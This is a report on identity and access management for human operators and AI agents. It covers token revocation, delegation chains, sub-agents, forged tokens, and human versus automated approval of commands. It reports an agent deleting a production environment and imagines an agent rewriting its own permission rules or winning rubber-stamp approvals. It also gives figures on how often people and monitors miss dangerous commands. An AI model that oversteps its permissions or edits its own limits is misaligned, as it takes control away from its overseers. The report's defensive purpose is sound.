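SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard way for a central directory to create, update and deactivate accounts in other systems, so that one change by the personnel department reaches all of them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, recommends combining SCIM with single sign-on to manage agents' accounts as well.

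Shared Signals is a framework for sending signed security messages between systems, and CAEP (the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile) defines the messages about sessions and access. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved both as final standards in September 2025. The foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* defines a message announcing that a particular session has been revoked. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list the issuer and subject among the ways to identify the person in such messages, so the control system can match a message to its own records. The foundation says the messages may concern "human or robotic users", so a company could end an agent's session the same way.

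Tokens are the hard part, because they can keep working after an account is disabled. Suppose Maria logs in at minute 0 and receives a 60-minute token, and the company dismisses her and disables her account at minute 5. The provider will no longer renew the token, but the control system checks signatures and expiry times without contacting the provider, so Maria can still use the token to resume the fleet for another 55 minutes.

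After Maria's account is disabled, she can still issue control actions until her token expires, a revocation message arrives or her login exceeds the maximum age, whichever comes first. The maximum login age works without a message because she can't log in again once her account is disabled.

| What the company relies on | Last control action possible | Time after dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the account only | minute 60 | 55 minutes |
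| A revocation message that takes 15 minutes | minute 20 | 15 minutes |
| A revocation message that takes 30 seconds | minute 5½ | 30 seconds |
| A five-minute login limit, last login at minute 0 | minute 5 | none |
| A five-minute login limit, last login at minute 4 | minute 9 | 4 minutes |

A control system that looks Maria up in its own list of operators before each command doesn't have to wait for her token to expire either. It will refuse her as soon as SCIM updates the list, although the update can be delayed because some directories send their changes in batches.

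The 55 minutes are realistic. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a service for building and deploying software, warns that without revocation messages the service may take up to an hour to detect that a user's account has been deleted. With those messages, Microsoft aims to respond in near real time, though delays of up to 15 minutes can occur, according to the page of the same name for Entra ID, its identity provider. Changes to group membership can take up to a day. Maria may therefore keep her access much longer if the company removes her from the "fleet operators" group without disabling her account than if it dismisses her, unless it also revokes her sessions by hand.

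Researchers at the security firm ERNW tested Microsoft's version and reported the results in Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). They requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and found that only 33 of the 740 they could check supported revocation messages. Azure DevOps supported them, but Azure Resource Manager, through which administrators start, stop and change cloud servers, showed no sign of support. The researchers then triggered revocations on four services and sent a request every ten seconds until one failed. Teams and SharePoint mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. The figures are rough, because the researchers took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, but the figures are well within Microsoft's 15 minutes.

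Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. A token is subject to revocation messages only if the program requesting it opts in, and Microsoft's own programs often didn't. Insinuator also notes that Microsoft offers no public way for other companies' systems to receive these messages. If Maria's employer wrote its own control system and uses Entra ID, it can't rely on them and needs the login limit or its own list. Microsoft also lets some tokens that are subject to revocation last up to 28 hours, because a message is supposed to end them early if necessary. If that message never came, Maria's 55 minutes could become more than a day. Seven of the 33 services issued such tokens.

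Some of this should improve. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), still a draft in July, sets out the minimum that products must support to exchange these messages. But revocation only prevents new commands. If Maria resumed the fleet at minute 4, it is still running at minute 60, and any limit she raised is still raised. Someone has to review her recent control actions and decide which to reverse.

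### If the identity provider is compromised

All of these measures depend on the identity provider's signature. Jones and colleagues write that a system that doesn't trust its provider to act reasonably "has no business using it".

Critics of single sign-on object that it concentrates risk. An attacker who controls the identity provider can act as any employee and command every system that accepts its tokens, whereas one who steals the "ops-admin" password can command only one fleet. The damage to accountability may be worse. An investigator who sees an entry under "ops-admin" at least knows that the user is unidentified, but a forged entry under Maria's identifier, with a recent passkey login, implicates an innocent person.

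Attackers have forged sign-on tokens using stolen signing keys at least twice on a large scale. In the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020, intruders entered many organisations' networks through a tampered software update. In some of them, they then stole the signing keys of the organisation's own identity system and forged tokens that cloud services accepted. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained one of Microsoft's own signing keys and used it to read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks allowed it to work for business accounts too.

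Keeping separate keys for separate purposes would not necessarily have helped. Bertocci points out that a system receiving an access token cannot determine which of the provider's published keys should have signed it. The system therefore has to accept them all, so an attacker needs only one of the signing keys to forge a token.

A forged token defeats most of the safeguards around Maria's command. The attacker can set `auth_time` and `acr` to any value, so a maximum login age has no effect. Requiring two people's approval doesn't help, since someone who can forge one operator's token can forge another's. Disabling Maria's account makes no difference unless the control system also checks its own list.

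The main defence is to keep the signing key in dedicated hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key. This prevents an attacker from taking the key, but not from using it while they are inside the provider's systems. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. The company can also compare the serial numbers in the control system's log with the provider's record of the tokens it issued. A forged token should have no match, or should duplicate a number that belongs to another session. This comparison usually happens after the command has run. With only a few control actions a night, the control system could make it before each one, but would then depend on the provider being reachable. In either case, an intruder who can alter the provider's records can defeat the comparison.

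For the most dangerous commands, a company could require a second proof of identity that doesn't come from the identity provider, such as a signature from a key each operator registered directly with the control system. An attacker would then have to compromise two systems. But the company would also have to issue, replace and cancel two sets of credentials, which is much of the work single sign-on was supposed to save.

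Passkeys resist phishing, but attackers may still get in by tricking a help desk into letting them replace one. Criminal groups have repeatedly phoned company help desks, posed as employees who had lost access, and persuaded staff to reset the account. The attacker then registers a new passkey and logs in. The provider issues a genuine token with a recent login and the highest `acr`, because the login did meet that standard.

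Requiring two operators helps here because the attacker has to deceive the help desk twice. Stricter checks before a reset, such as a call to the employee's manager or a visit in person, also help. Neither `acr` nor `amr` shows when the user registered the passkey, so the control system can't tell from them whether Maria has used a key for two years or someone registered it ten minutes ago. But CAEP includes a message for credential changes, and a control system that received one could refuse that person's control actions for a day.

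The delay would also apply to Maria if she had really lost her key. If she were the only engineer on call that night, the company would have to wake a colleague or use a break-glass account, which is an emergency account for when normal login fails. Every use of that account would be followed by an alert and a review. Because break-glass accounts often bypass the identity provider, they are useful in an emergency but also attractive to the same attackers.

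## The case for separate agent identities with the person recorded as delegator

When an agent works in Maria's browser, the control system receives accurate details of her login but nothing to show that an agent is acting. Supporters of separate agent identities argue that software should never log in as a person. They want each agent to have its own identity and credentials, and when it acts for someone, they want the record to show both the agent and that person.

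NIST bases its case on the old rule against sharing passwords. People now routinely give agents their personal and work credentials so that the agents can reach data and services. NIST likens this to lending a colleague a password and calls it "a bad idea in all contexts". The harm is greatest in fields such as finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who carried out a transaction. An agent that runs under a developer's account on a laptop can also do everything the developer can, and the company has no central list of the agents it is running. NIST expects local agents to persist and suggests running them in a sandbox, which limits what they can access.

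South reaches the same position by considering how requests are logged. Companies often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from its user, and South wants explicit delegation instead. Agents that operate a screen rather than call a programming interface are the hardest case, because a website can barely distinguish their clicks from the user's.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers more specific advice in *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*. It says an agent needs both an identity distinct from any person's and its own permissions, limited to its tasks and never inherited from a person. Companies tend to treat these two requirements as one. AWS recommends tagging every agent's role and setting an organisation-wide rule that stops tagged agents from taking on a human operator's role. Because that rule misses any agent whose role wasn't tagged,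 AWS also recommends that each human role have its own restrictions on who can take it on.

### Impersonation and delegation in a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how impersonation and delegation tokens differ. Both would have Maria's identifier as the subject (`sub`), but only the delegation token would also identify the agent, in an actor claim (`act`).

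Impersonation in this sense doesn't require theft or excessive access. An identity provider can deliberately issue an impersonation token that works once, for one command. The agent could do little damage with it, but the log would still record the command as Maria's.

Since both tokens have Maria as the subject, a control system that only looks up the subject in its list of operators would accept a delegated agent as her. The system also has to check for an actor, which different products record in different places. In a method that AWS describes for its Cognito login service, the agent is the subject and the user appears in a custom claim called `onBehalfOf`, which reverses the standard's layout. A company that uses both formats has to translate between them before searching its logs for everything one agent did.

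### Workload identity

An agent has to prove which agent it is before an identity provider can put the agent's name in a token. Giving it an API key would bring back the problem of bearer credentials. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that runs a program attest to the program's identity.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of specifications for giving programs their own identities. Each program has an identifier written as an address, such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/deploy-agent-14`. When the program starts, a provisioning service collects evidence about it, such as where it is running and how it was deployed. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential for that identifier and renews it automatically, so nobody has to paste a secret into a configuration file. One of SPIFFE's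 credential formats is still a bearer token, but the others require the program to prove that it holds a private key.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, apply this to agents. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools. Each agent must have exactly one identifier and credentials that expire. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so the program around it holds them. Someone who plants instructions in a web page might still trick the model into misusing the agent's authority, but could not get it to disclose the credentials.

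Workload identity has limits that matter for control actions. South points out that it relies on control of the infrastructure, so a second company cannot check the evidence. It also establishes what a program is, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model and version, which South would add to the identity. Even then, the credential would not show whose instructions the agent was following, so that information has to come from delegation.

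These proposals are not final. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but only as a starting point for a standard, and has replaced it with a successor of its own. NIST has released a summary of the comments it received on its own project and is still inviting more, according to the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the project's term for AI).

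### From Maria to a sub-agent

Suppose that at 03:02, with the fleet running again, Maria asks deploy-agent-14 to finish the delayed release by 06:00. She logs in at the identity provider and authorises the agent to deploy the release and to change how many servers the fleet may update at once. The agent authenticates with its own credential and never handles her passkey. It receives a token that identifies her as the subject and the agent as the program acting for her.

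At 03:18 the work is going slowly, so deploy-agent-14 starts a sub-agent, rollout-3, to manage the pace. The platform gives rollout-3 its own identity, and deploy-agent-14 calls it with a token that identifies Maria. The fleet's control system would reject that token because it is addressed to rollout-3, so rollout-3 exchanges it for another at the identity provider.

The request contains two tokens. The subject token represents Maria, for whom rollout-3 wants to act, and the actor token represents rollout-3 itself. The provider validates both, decides whether this sub-agent may act for her, and issues a new token:

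```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "24a9f1c7",
  "aud": "https://fleet.example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/agent/rollout-3",
  "scope": "fleet:set-limit",
  "jti": "e07b52d9",
  "iat": 1794280740,
  "exp": 1794281040,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/rollout-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/deploy-agent-14"
    }
  }
}
```

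The token's subject is Maria, the outer `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that called the current one. The token expires after five minutes and permits only changes to the limit, although Maria also allowed deploy-agent-14 to deploy the release. Engineers use the term "scope attenuation" for this narrowing of permissions at each step.

At 03:20 rollout-3 raises the limit from 10 servers at a time to 50. This is a control action, and no person approved it. The company now has four records:

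| Time | Kept by | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02 | Identity provider | Maria logs in and authorises deploy-agent-14 until 06:00 |
| 03:18 | Agent platform | deploy-agent-14 starts rollout-3, which receives its own identity |
| 03:19 | Identity provider | rollout-3 obtains a token to change limits on Maria's behalf |
| 03:20 | Control system | rollout-3, for Maria and via deploy-agent-14, raises the limit from 10 to 50 |

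An investigator can start from the last entry, use the token's serial number to find the exchange at 03:19, and work back to Maria. Kasselman and colleagues would require tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the action, the decision to allow it, and an identifier that links related requests. The linking identifier matters most when agents run as separate services. AWS explains that its logs show no chain of roles in that case, so the agents have to pass an identifier with each message.

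The control system the company built for single sign-on would refuse this token, because the token contains no login time and comes from a program that isn't approved for operators. To accept it, the company would have to write a second rule for delegated agents. That is a useful safeguard, because someone would have to decide which control actions agents may issue.

### Access to other companies' systems

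Token exchange is simplest inside one company. Suppose deploy-agent-14 also has to post a notice on another firm's status page, which Maria normally reaches through her employer's single sign-on. Usually, she would log in to the status page and approve the agent's connection there, and her employer's identity provider would have no record of that connection.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes routing the request through the identity provider instead. The agent's application sends the provider evidence of Maria's login. The provider checks its own policy and signs a grant addressed to the status page's authorisation server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token. Maria's employer can then see the connection and block it centrally, and Maria has one fewer approval screen.

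The grant gives the application access on Maria's behalf "without a direct user-approval step" at the other firm's server. Her identifier in the resulting token may therefore show only that she had logged in and that an administrator allowed this application to act for users like her.

The proposal also doesn't settle how to identify the agent. An application may include an actor token in its request, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later specifications to define how the provider should check that token and whether the grant should contain an `act` claim. They warn that an application could pair a valid token about a user with an unrelated actor token and so overstate what the actor may do. McGuinness (2026) addresses this gap in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, arguing that existing standards provide the components but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different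 kinds of token or to indicate what type of entity an actor is. Both documents are drafts that expire in November 2026.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

The best-known case involving an agent working with a person's permissions is an outage at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of the company's 39 regions, in mainland China.

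The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* says employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, though The Decoder notes that such changes would normally require it.

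Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the interruption brief and said no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

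The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which Amazon business was involved.

The accounts of the December interruption agree more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. In both, an engineer was using Kiro, a role had broader permissions than it should have, and one service failed in one region. They differ on whether the agent contributed to the failure. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders can't check which permissions Kiro used or what it asked before acting.

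If the Financial Times is right about the permissions, Amazon had done what AWS advises its customers against. A separate role for Kiro, without permission to delete a production environment, would have prevented the deletion however broad the engineer's role was. But a separate identity with the same permissions would have changed only the log, which would have named Kiro. Amazon also has a point that access controls can be misconfigured for anyone, since an administrator could give an agent's role too many permissions as easily as an engineer's. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence for giving agents narrower permissions than people, but weak evidence for logging their actions under separate names.

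Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This adds a second person, so it is closer to named approval than to a separate agent identity. The Stack observed that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents. If it covers only engineers, an agent with its own production role could avoid the review.

### Where the two views part

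Supporters of a named person behind every control action and supporters of separate agent identities would all abolish "ops-admin", stop agents from using Maria's browser session, and make her log in as herself when she gives an important instruction, but they disagree about what happened at 03:20.

Under the named-person rule, rollout-3 could have asked for a higher limit, but Maria or another operator would have had to approve the increase to 50. Under the rival view, the command was legitimate without that approval because Maria had authorised changes to the limit, the identity provider had checked the sub-agent's right to act for her, and the log showed all of this.

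The usual argument for the second position is that agents issue too many commands for a person to review. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of commands within seconds. The argument is persuasive for ordinary actions but less so for control actions, since Maria's fleet received only three of those in a night. It becomes stronger once agents supervise other agents. If deploy-agent-14 started twenty sub-agents and each adjusted its own group of servers every half hour, Maria would face forty requests an hour and would probably stop reading them.

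Some supporters of delegation still want people involved in control actions. South would send high-consequence decisions outside an agent's agreed limits to a human operator. But Maria would set those limits in advance, and the agent could do anything within them without further approval, even issue a command that changed what other agents could do.

Some agents also act for nobody in particular. AWS allows an autonomous agent to work under only its own service identity, and Kasselman and colleagues require the log to include a delegating user or system only when there is one. For such agents, a company can record at most an owner, the person responsible for the agent's existence and permissions. Knowing the owner helps an investigator less than knowing the delegator. Maria gave deploy-agent-14 a particular task eighteen minutes before the limit changed, whereas the agent's owner might have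 registered it a year earlier and not thought about it since.

### Long chains

A long chain of delegation gives an investigator more information, but the control system can act on little of it. Jones and colleagues require a system that receives a token to base its access decision only on the main claims and the current actor, with earlier actors listed for information. Suppose another agent, web-reader-2, had passed on the request to raise the limit after reading a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. The token would include its name, but a control system that followed the standard couldn't refuse the command for that reason.

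The identity provider checks each actor when that actor requests a token, so a company that wants to keep web-reader-2 out of control actions has to put the rule there. The provider can base this decision on the standard's `may_act` claim, which identifies who may act for the subject. However, the agents in the delegation chain don't sign it, so a compromised provider could invent the whole chain.

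A careless request can also leave the agents out of the record. If rollout-3 sends the subject token without the actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, with Maria as the subject and no `act` claim. The provider should refuse such requests from agents, because a sub-agent's command would otherwise look much like Maria's own.

Withdrawing authority also takes time, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Maria cancels her authorisation at 03:21, deploy-agent-14 may lose its access at once while rollout-3 keeps a working token until 03:24. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the provider. This saves time, but South describes revocation along such chains as largely unsolved and suggests limiting how often a token may be used. A token for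 changing the fleet's limit needs to work only once.

### Several users and departing owners

Each of the standard's tokens has only one subject, which doesn't suit an agent that a whole team uses. In South's example, an agent in a chat channel answers questions using the finance director's permissions and reveals salaries to people who aren't allowed to see them. South found no popular protocol for shared agents.

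An agent that holds one person's authorisation for control actions may also use it to carry out someone else's request. Suppose deploy-agent-14 takes requests in the on-call team's channel and holds Maria's authorisation. Daniel, a trainee who may view the fleet but not change it, asks the agent to speed things up. If the agent uses Maria's authorisation, the limit goes up and the log names her. The company can prevent this by requiring a fresh token for whoever made the request. Daniel's request would then fail. AWS's service for agent identities follows a similar principle by storing tokens for outside services separately for each agent and each user.

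That works when one person makes one request, but less well when Maria asks for the release by 06:00, a colleague moves the deadline to 04:00, and the agent raises the limit because of both messages. The token has room for only one of them, so the company would also have to keep the conversation and link it to the token's serial number.

When Maria leaves, the company can disable her account without stopping her agent, because the agent has its own identity. The drawback is that the agent then keeps running without her. South would also use SCIM to transfer an agent's ownership, and describes a proposed extension that would list each agent's owners.

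Updating the owner's name doesn't renew the agent's authority. If Maria leaves and her manager becomes the owner, any authorisation she gave should end with her employment, and the manager should have to review what the agent does before granting a new one. Otherwise the manager inherits decisions that nobody has reviewed. The old log entries should keep Maria's name, since she was the delegator at the time. If no one takes over, the safest course is to suspend the agent and remove its access everywhere, because a forgotten agent with working credentials gives an attacker a lasting way in.

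### A delegator who never saw the action

Even in a short chain with one user and a current owner, it is unclear what Maria's name means in the 03:20 record. She asked for a release by 06:00 and allowed changes to the limit. She didn't know that rollout-3 existed, and she might have refused to let it update 50 servers at a time just an hour after a failed release.

The entry is accurate, and it is fairer to her than an impersonation record, which would suggest that she raised the limit herself. It also lets the investigator start by asking what she told deploy-agent-14 to do. Her answer can explain the instruction but not the choice of 50. The company needs the agents' own logs to explain that choice, though a language model's account of its reasons may not be reliable.

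Logs can easily omit the instruction. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's task its mission and expect a planning step to turn it into a list of permissions, but their draft doesn't cover that step, and their minimum log doesn't include the mission. A company that recorded only the minimum would know that Maria had permitted changes to the limit, but not that she had done so to meet a deadline three hours away.

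Maria's identifier could also appear in the same field after different events. She might have approved the increase to 50, authorised an agent to change limits, or only logged in while an administrator's policy allowed an application to act for her. A company that adopts delegation should record, next to her name, which of these happened. Its control system could then accept the weakest, a login under an administrator's policy, for reading a server's status but not for raising a limit.

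## The case for standing rules instead of individual approvals

The 03:20 change was recorded under Maria's name, but nobody had ever decided that updating 50 servers at a time was acceptable. Supporters of standing rules would have settled that question in advance, during normal working hours. They want people to write rules for what agents may do, colleagues to review those rules, and automated accounts to apply them without asking anyone. They argue that individual approvals slow the work down and that people soon grant them out of habit, so the person named on an approval may never have read the request.

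### Google's production model

Google built a version of this model for its own engineers years before agents were common. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer et al., 2020) describes the project, called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to production (the systems that serve real users) must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail.

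The motive was partly that rare mistakes add up across many engineers. In the conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then about 1.4% for a team of 14, but more than 75% for a hundred such teams. They concede that automation makes mistakes too, but argue that a company has to fix each of those only once, whereas people keep joining and leaving.

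Many changes reach production as code or configuration. Google (2024) describes a control meant to stop its staff from changing source code, running programs or configuring jobs in production without a colleague's review.

Google routes commands that engineers still have to give by hand through a checking proxy, a program that sits between people and servers. When an engineer sends a command to stop a job, the proxy logs it and looks up the policy for that tool. In Google's published example, the policy lets members of an administrators' group run the command once someone from a group of lead administrators has approved it. The proxy waits for that approval, runs the command and returns the result. Servers refuse direct administrative connections except in emergencies. The proxy also passes on the engineer's identity and never runs a request under a role of its own, which avoids the "dashboard-svc"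 problem.

Google's model therefore keeps individual approval for risky commands and drops it for safe ones, such as listing how much capacity a service uses.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of postmortems (written reviews of past incidents), and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides give neither the criteria nor the sample size. The estimate also leaves out outages that the new controls might cause, though Google lists faulty policies and unavailable proxies among the risks. *The demon of the gaps*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on reliability engineering, objects to this way of thinking more generally, because reliability work improves the odds rather than neatly removing a class of failure. The 13%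 is a reasonable sign that the controls were worth having at Google, but a poor basis for predicting their effect elsewhere.

It also contains little about agents. Google trusts automation whose code a colleague has read, whereas an agent built on a language model chooses steps that nobody has reviewed. A company that adopts Google's approach should make its agents go through the proxy, as engineers do.

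### How approvals become automatic

NIST compares clicking "allow" by reflex to the effect of "MFA bombing", in which an attacker keeps sending login notifications until the victim approves one. Reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide. One of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described learning to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

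The AI company Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would accept those too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated safeguard, a separate model that checks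 each command against written rules and the user's request, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The counts also suggest that a person would add little to the check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so operators protecting a real fleet might do considerably better.

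Code review, on which Google's model depends, may become habitual too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code in public projects, made over seven months by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

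Approvals also fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and fewer prompts would not have helped.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary actions, and Maria would hardly tire of approving three control actions a night. But she might still not check each one carefully, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

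### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a month, 20 of them harmful. Those two numbers are invented, but the detection rates below come from Anthropic's tests.

| Who checks the requests | Detection rate | Harmful requests allowed per month |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has already seen 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19.0 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 17.3 |
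| An automated check, on real cases | 83% | 3.4 |
| An automated check, on the testers' commands | 89% | 2.2 |

The 83% comes from an earlier version of the check, which Anthropic ran on just 52 overreaching actions that agents had attempted in its employees' sessions. That version also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 40 a month here.

Sending fewer requests to a person helps only if the rule selects enough of the harmful ones. If the rule sends a share *s* of the 20 harmful requests to a person, who catches a share *d* of those, then the number allowed is 20 × (1 − *s* × *d*). If the rule sent Maria only half of the harmful requests, she would have to catch just over 27% of those to match someone who reviewed every request and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones. If the rule sent her 80% and she caught 60% of those, the number allowed would fall from 17.3 to 10.4.

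A company can measure its own value of *d*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### The people behind a rule

Standing rules move the person's name from the action to the rule. The company might have written this one for the fleet:

```
rule: update-limit
version: 14
allow: up to 10 servers at a time
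allow: up to 50, if no release has failed in the past 6 hours
otherwise: refuse, and ask the on-call operator
written_by: 24a9f1c7 (Maria)
reviewed_by: 7be03d55 (Priya)
may_change: release-leads, after review by a colleague
```

With this rule in force, the control system would have refused the increase at 03:20 because a release had failed at 02:10. On a night without a failed release, it would have accepted 50 and logged rollout-3 and "update-limit, version 14". An investigator could look up that version and find two people who had considered the number 50. They might have done so months earlier, though, so they could explain why the company allows 50 but not why an agent wanted it that night.

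The names in a rule's history need as much care as those in the log. Git, the usual software for tracking changes to code, records whatever author name the user has configured, so the company should take the names from the logins people used to submit and approve the change.

Editing the rule is itself a control action, and it usually has a wider effect than any action the rule governs. Rollout-3 raised the limit for one release, but changing 10 to 100 in version 15 would raise it for every agent, every night, until someone changed it back. A passkey on the resume button also protects very little if anyone with the "ops-admin" password can edit the rules. A rule change should therefore require at least what the resume command requires, including a personal account and a recent login, and the author should never be the reviewer.

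People also create rules without thinking of them as rules. Clicking "don't ask again" creates one in a second, without review. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had done this for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. About half of active command-line users had also written rules allowing shell commands, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. AWS advises companies to limit each standing permission to a specific command, parameter or resource, to keep it revocable, and never to approve a whole type of operation.

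The link to a person also weakens when a model interprets the rules. People at Anthropic wrote the categories that its automated check blocks, such as destroying data or disabling logging, but the model decides whether a particular command belongs to one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, a decision that no person had written. AWS wants fixed logic to make the final decision on which requests need a person, because hostile text in a request could mislead a model. Anthropic reduces that risk by hiding the agent's explanations and its tools' output from the check. An investigator can trace fixed logic to its author much more easily, but it covers only what the author managed to specify.

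### When users write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. A second group decided only the 10 actions that a model referred to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

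The rule-writers blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. The difference between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The likely reason is that most of the rules still required case-by-case approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the software asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Only 46 unwanted actions fell under an "allow" or "never" rule, and 31 of those were blocked. That is slightly better than case-by-case approval achieved, but the comparison isn't fair because participants chose which categories to decide in advance.

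Yan's result is a good reason not to rely on ordinary users to write the rules. It counts less against Google's model, in which specialists write the rules and colleagues review them. The participants' reluctance was also understandable, because they didn't know what cases their rules would have to cover.

### Cases the rules don't foresee

Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, acknowledges that automated changes can't address every case, especially during an incident. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in the fleet's software at 03:30, the safest course might be to patch several hundred servers at once, but version 14 of the rule would forbid it. Maria would need a way to override the rule under her own name.

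Google keeps an emergency access route but makes it inconvenient. Emergency access to its most sensitive services needs a colleague's approval, except when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. Staff review each use afterward, partly to find out which missing tool or rule made it necessary.

Rules can also be too permissive in ways their writers didn't expect. If a rule lets each agent update 10 servers at a time, five sub-agents could update 50 at once without breaking it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the general point that every action in a sequence can look safe even when the sequence as a whole is not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents can also go beyond their task while staying within their permissions.

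The most serious objection is that an automated account may be able to change its own rules, which leaves no person involved. If deploy-agent-14 could edit the fleet's rules, it could publish a version 15 that allowed 50 servers, then follow it, and the log would show no violation. By default, Anthropic's check blocks agents from modifying their own permission settings. A company can go further and store the rules where no agent's account can edit them.

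The agent could still get much the same result legitimately. Suppose it proposes version 15, and Priya, who has approved its last forty proposals, approves this one too. Her name would be in the history, but the agent would in effect have written its own limit. The findings of Yu and colleagues give some reason to expect this. A company could respond by requiring a person to draft any rule that governs agents.

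### Approving everything, by risk or by plan

Approving every action works when requests are few and the operator can understand each one. This is true of the fleet's control actions but not of its ordinary ones. Users also tend to stop approving every action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some had apparently switched from approving actions to watching the agent work.

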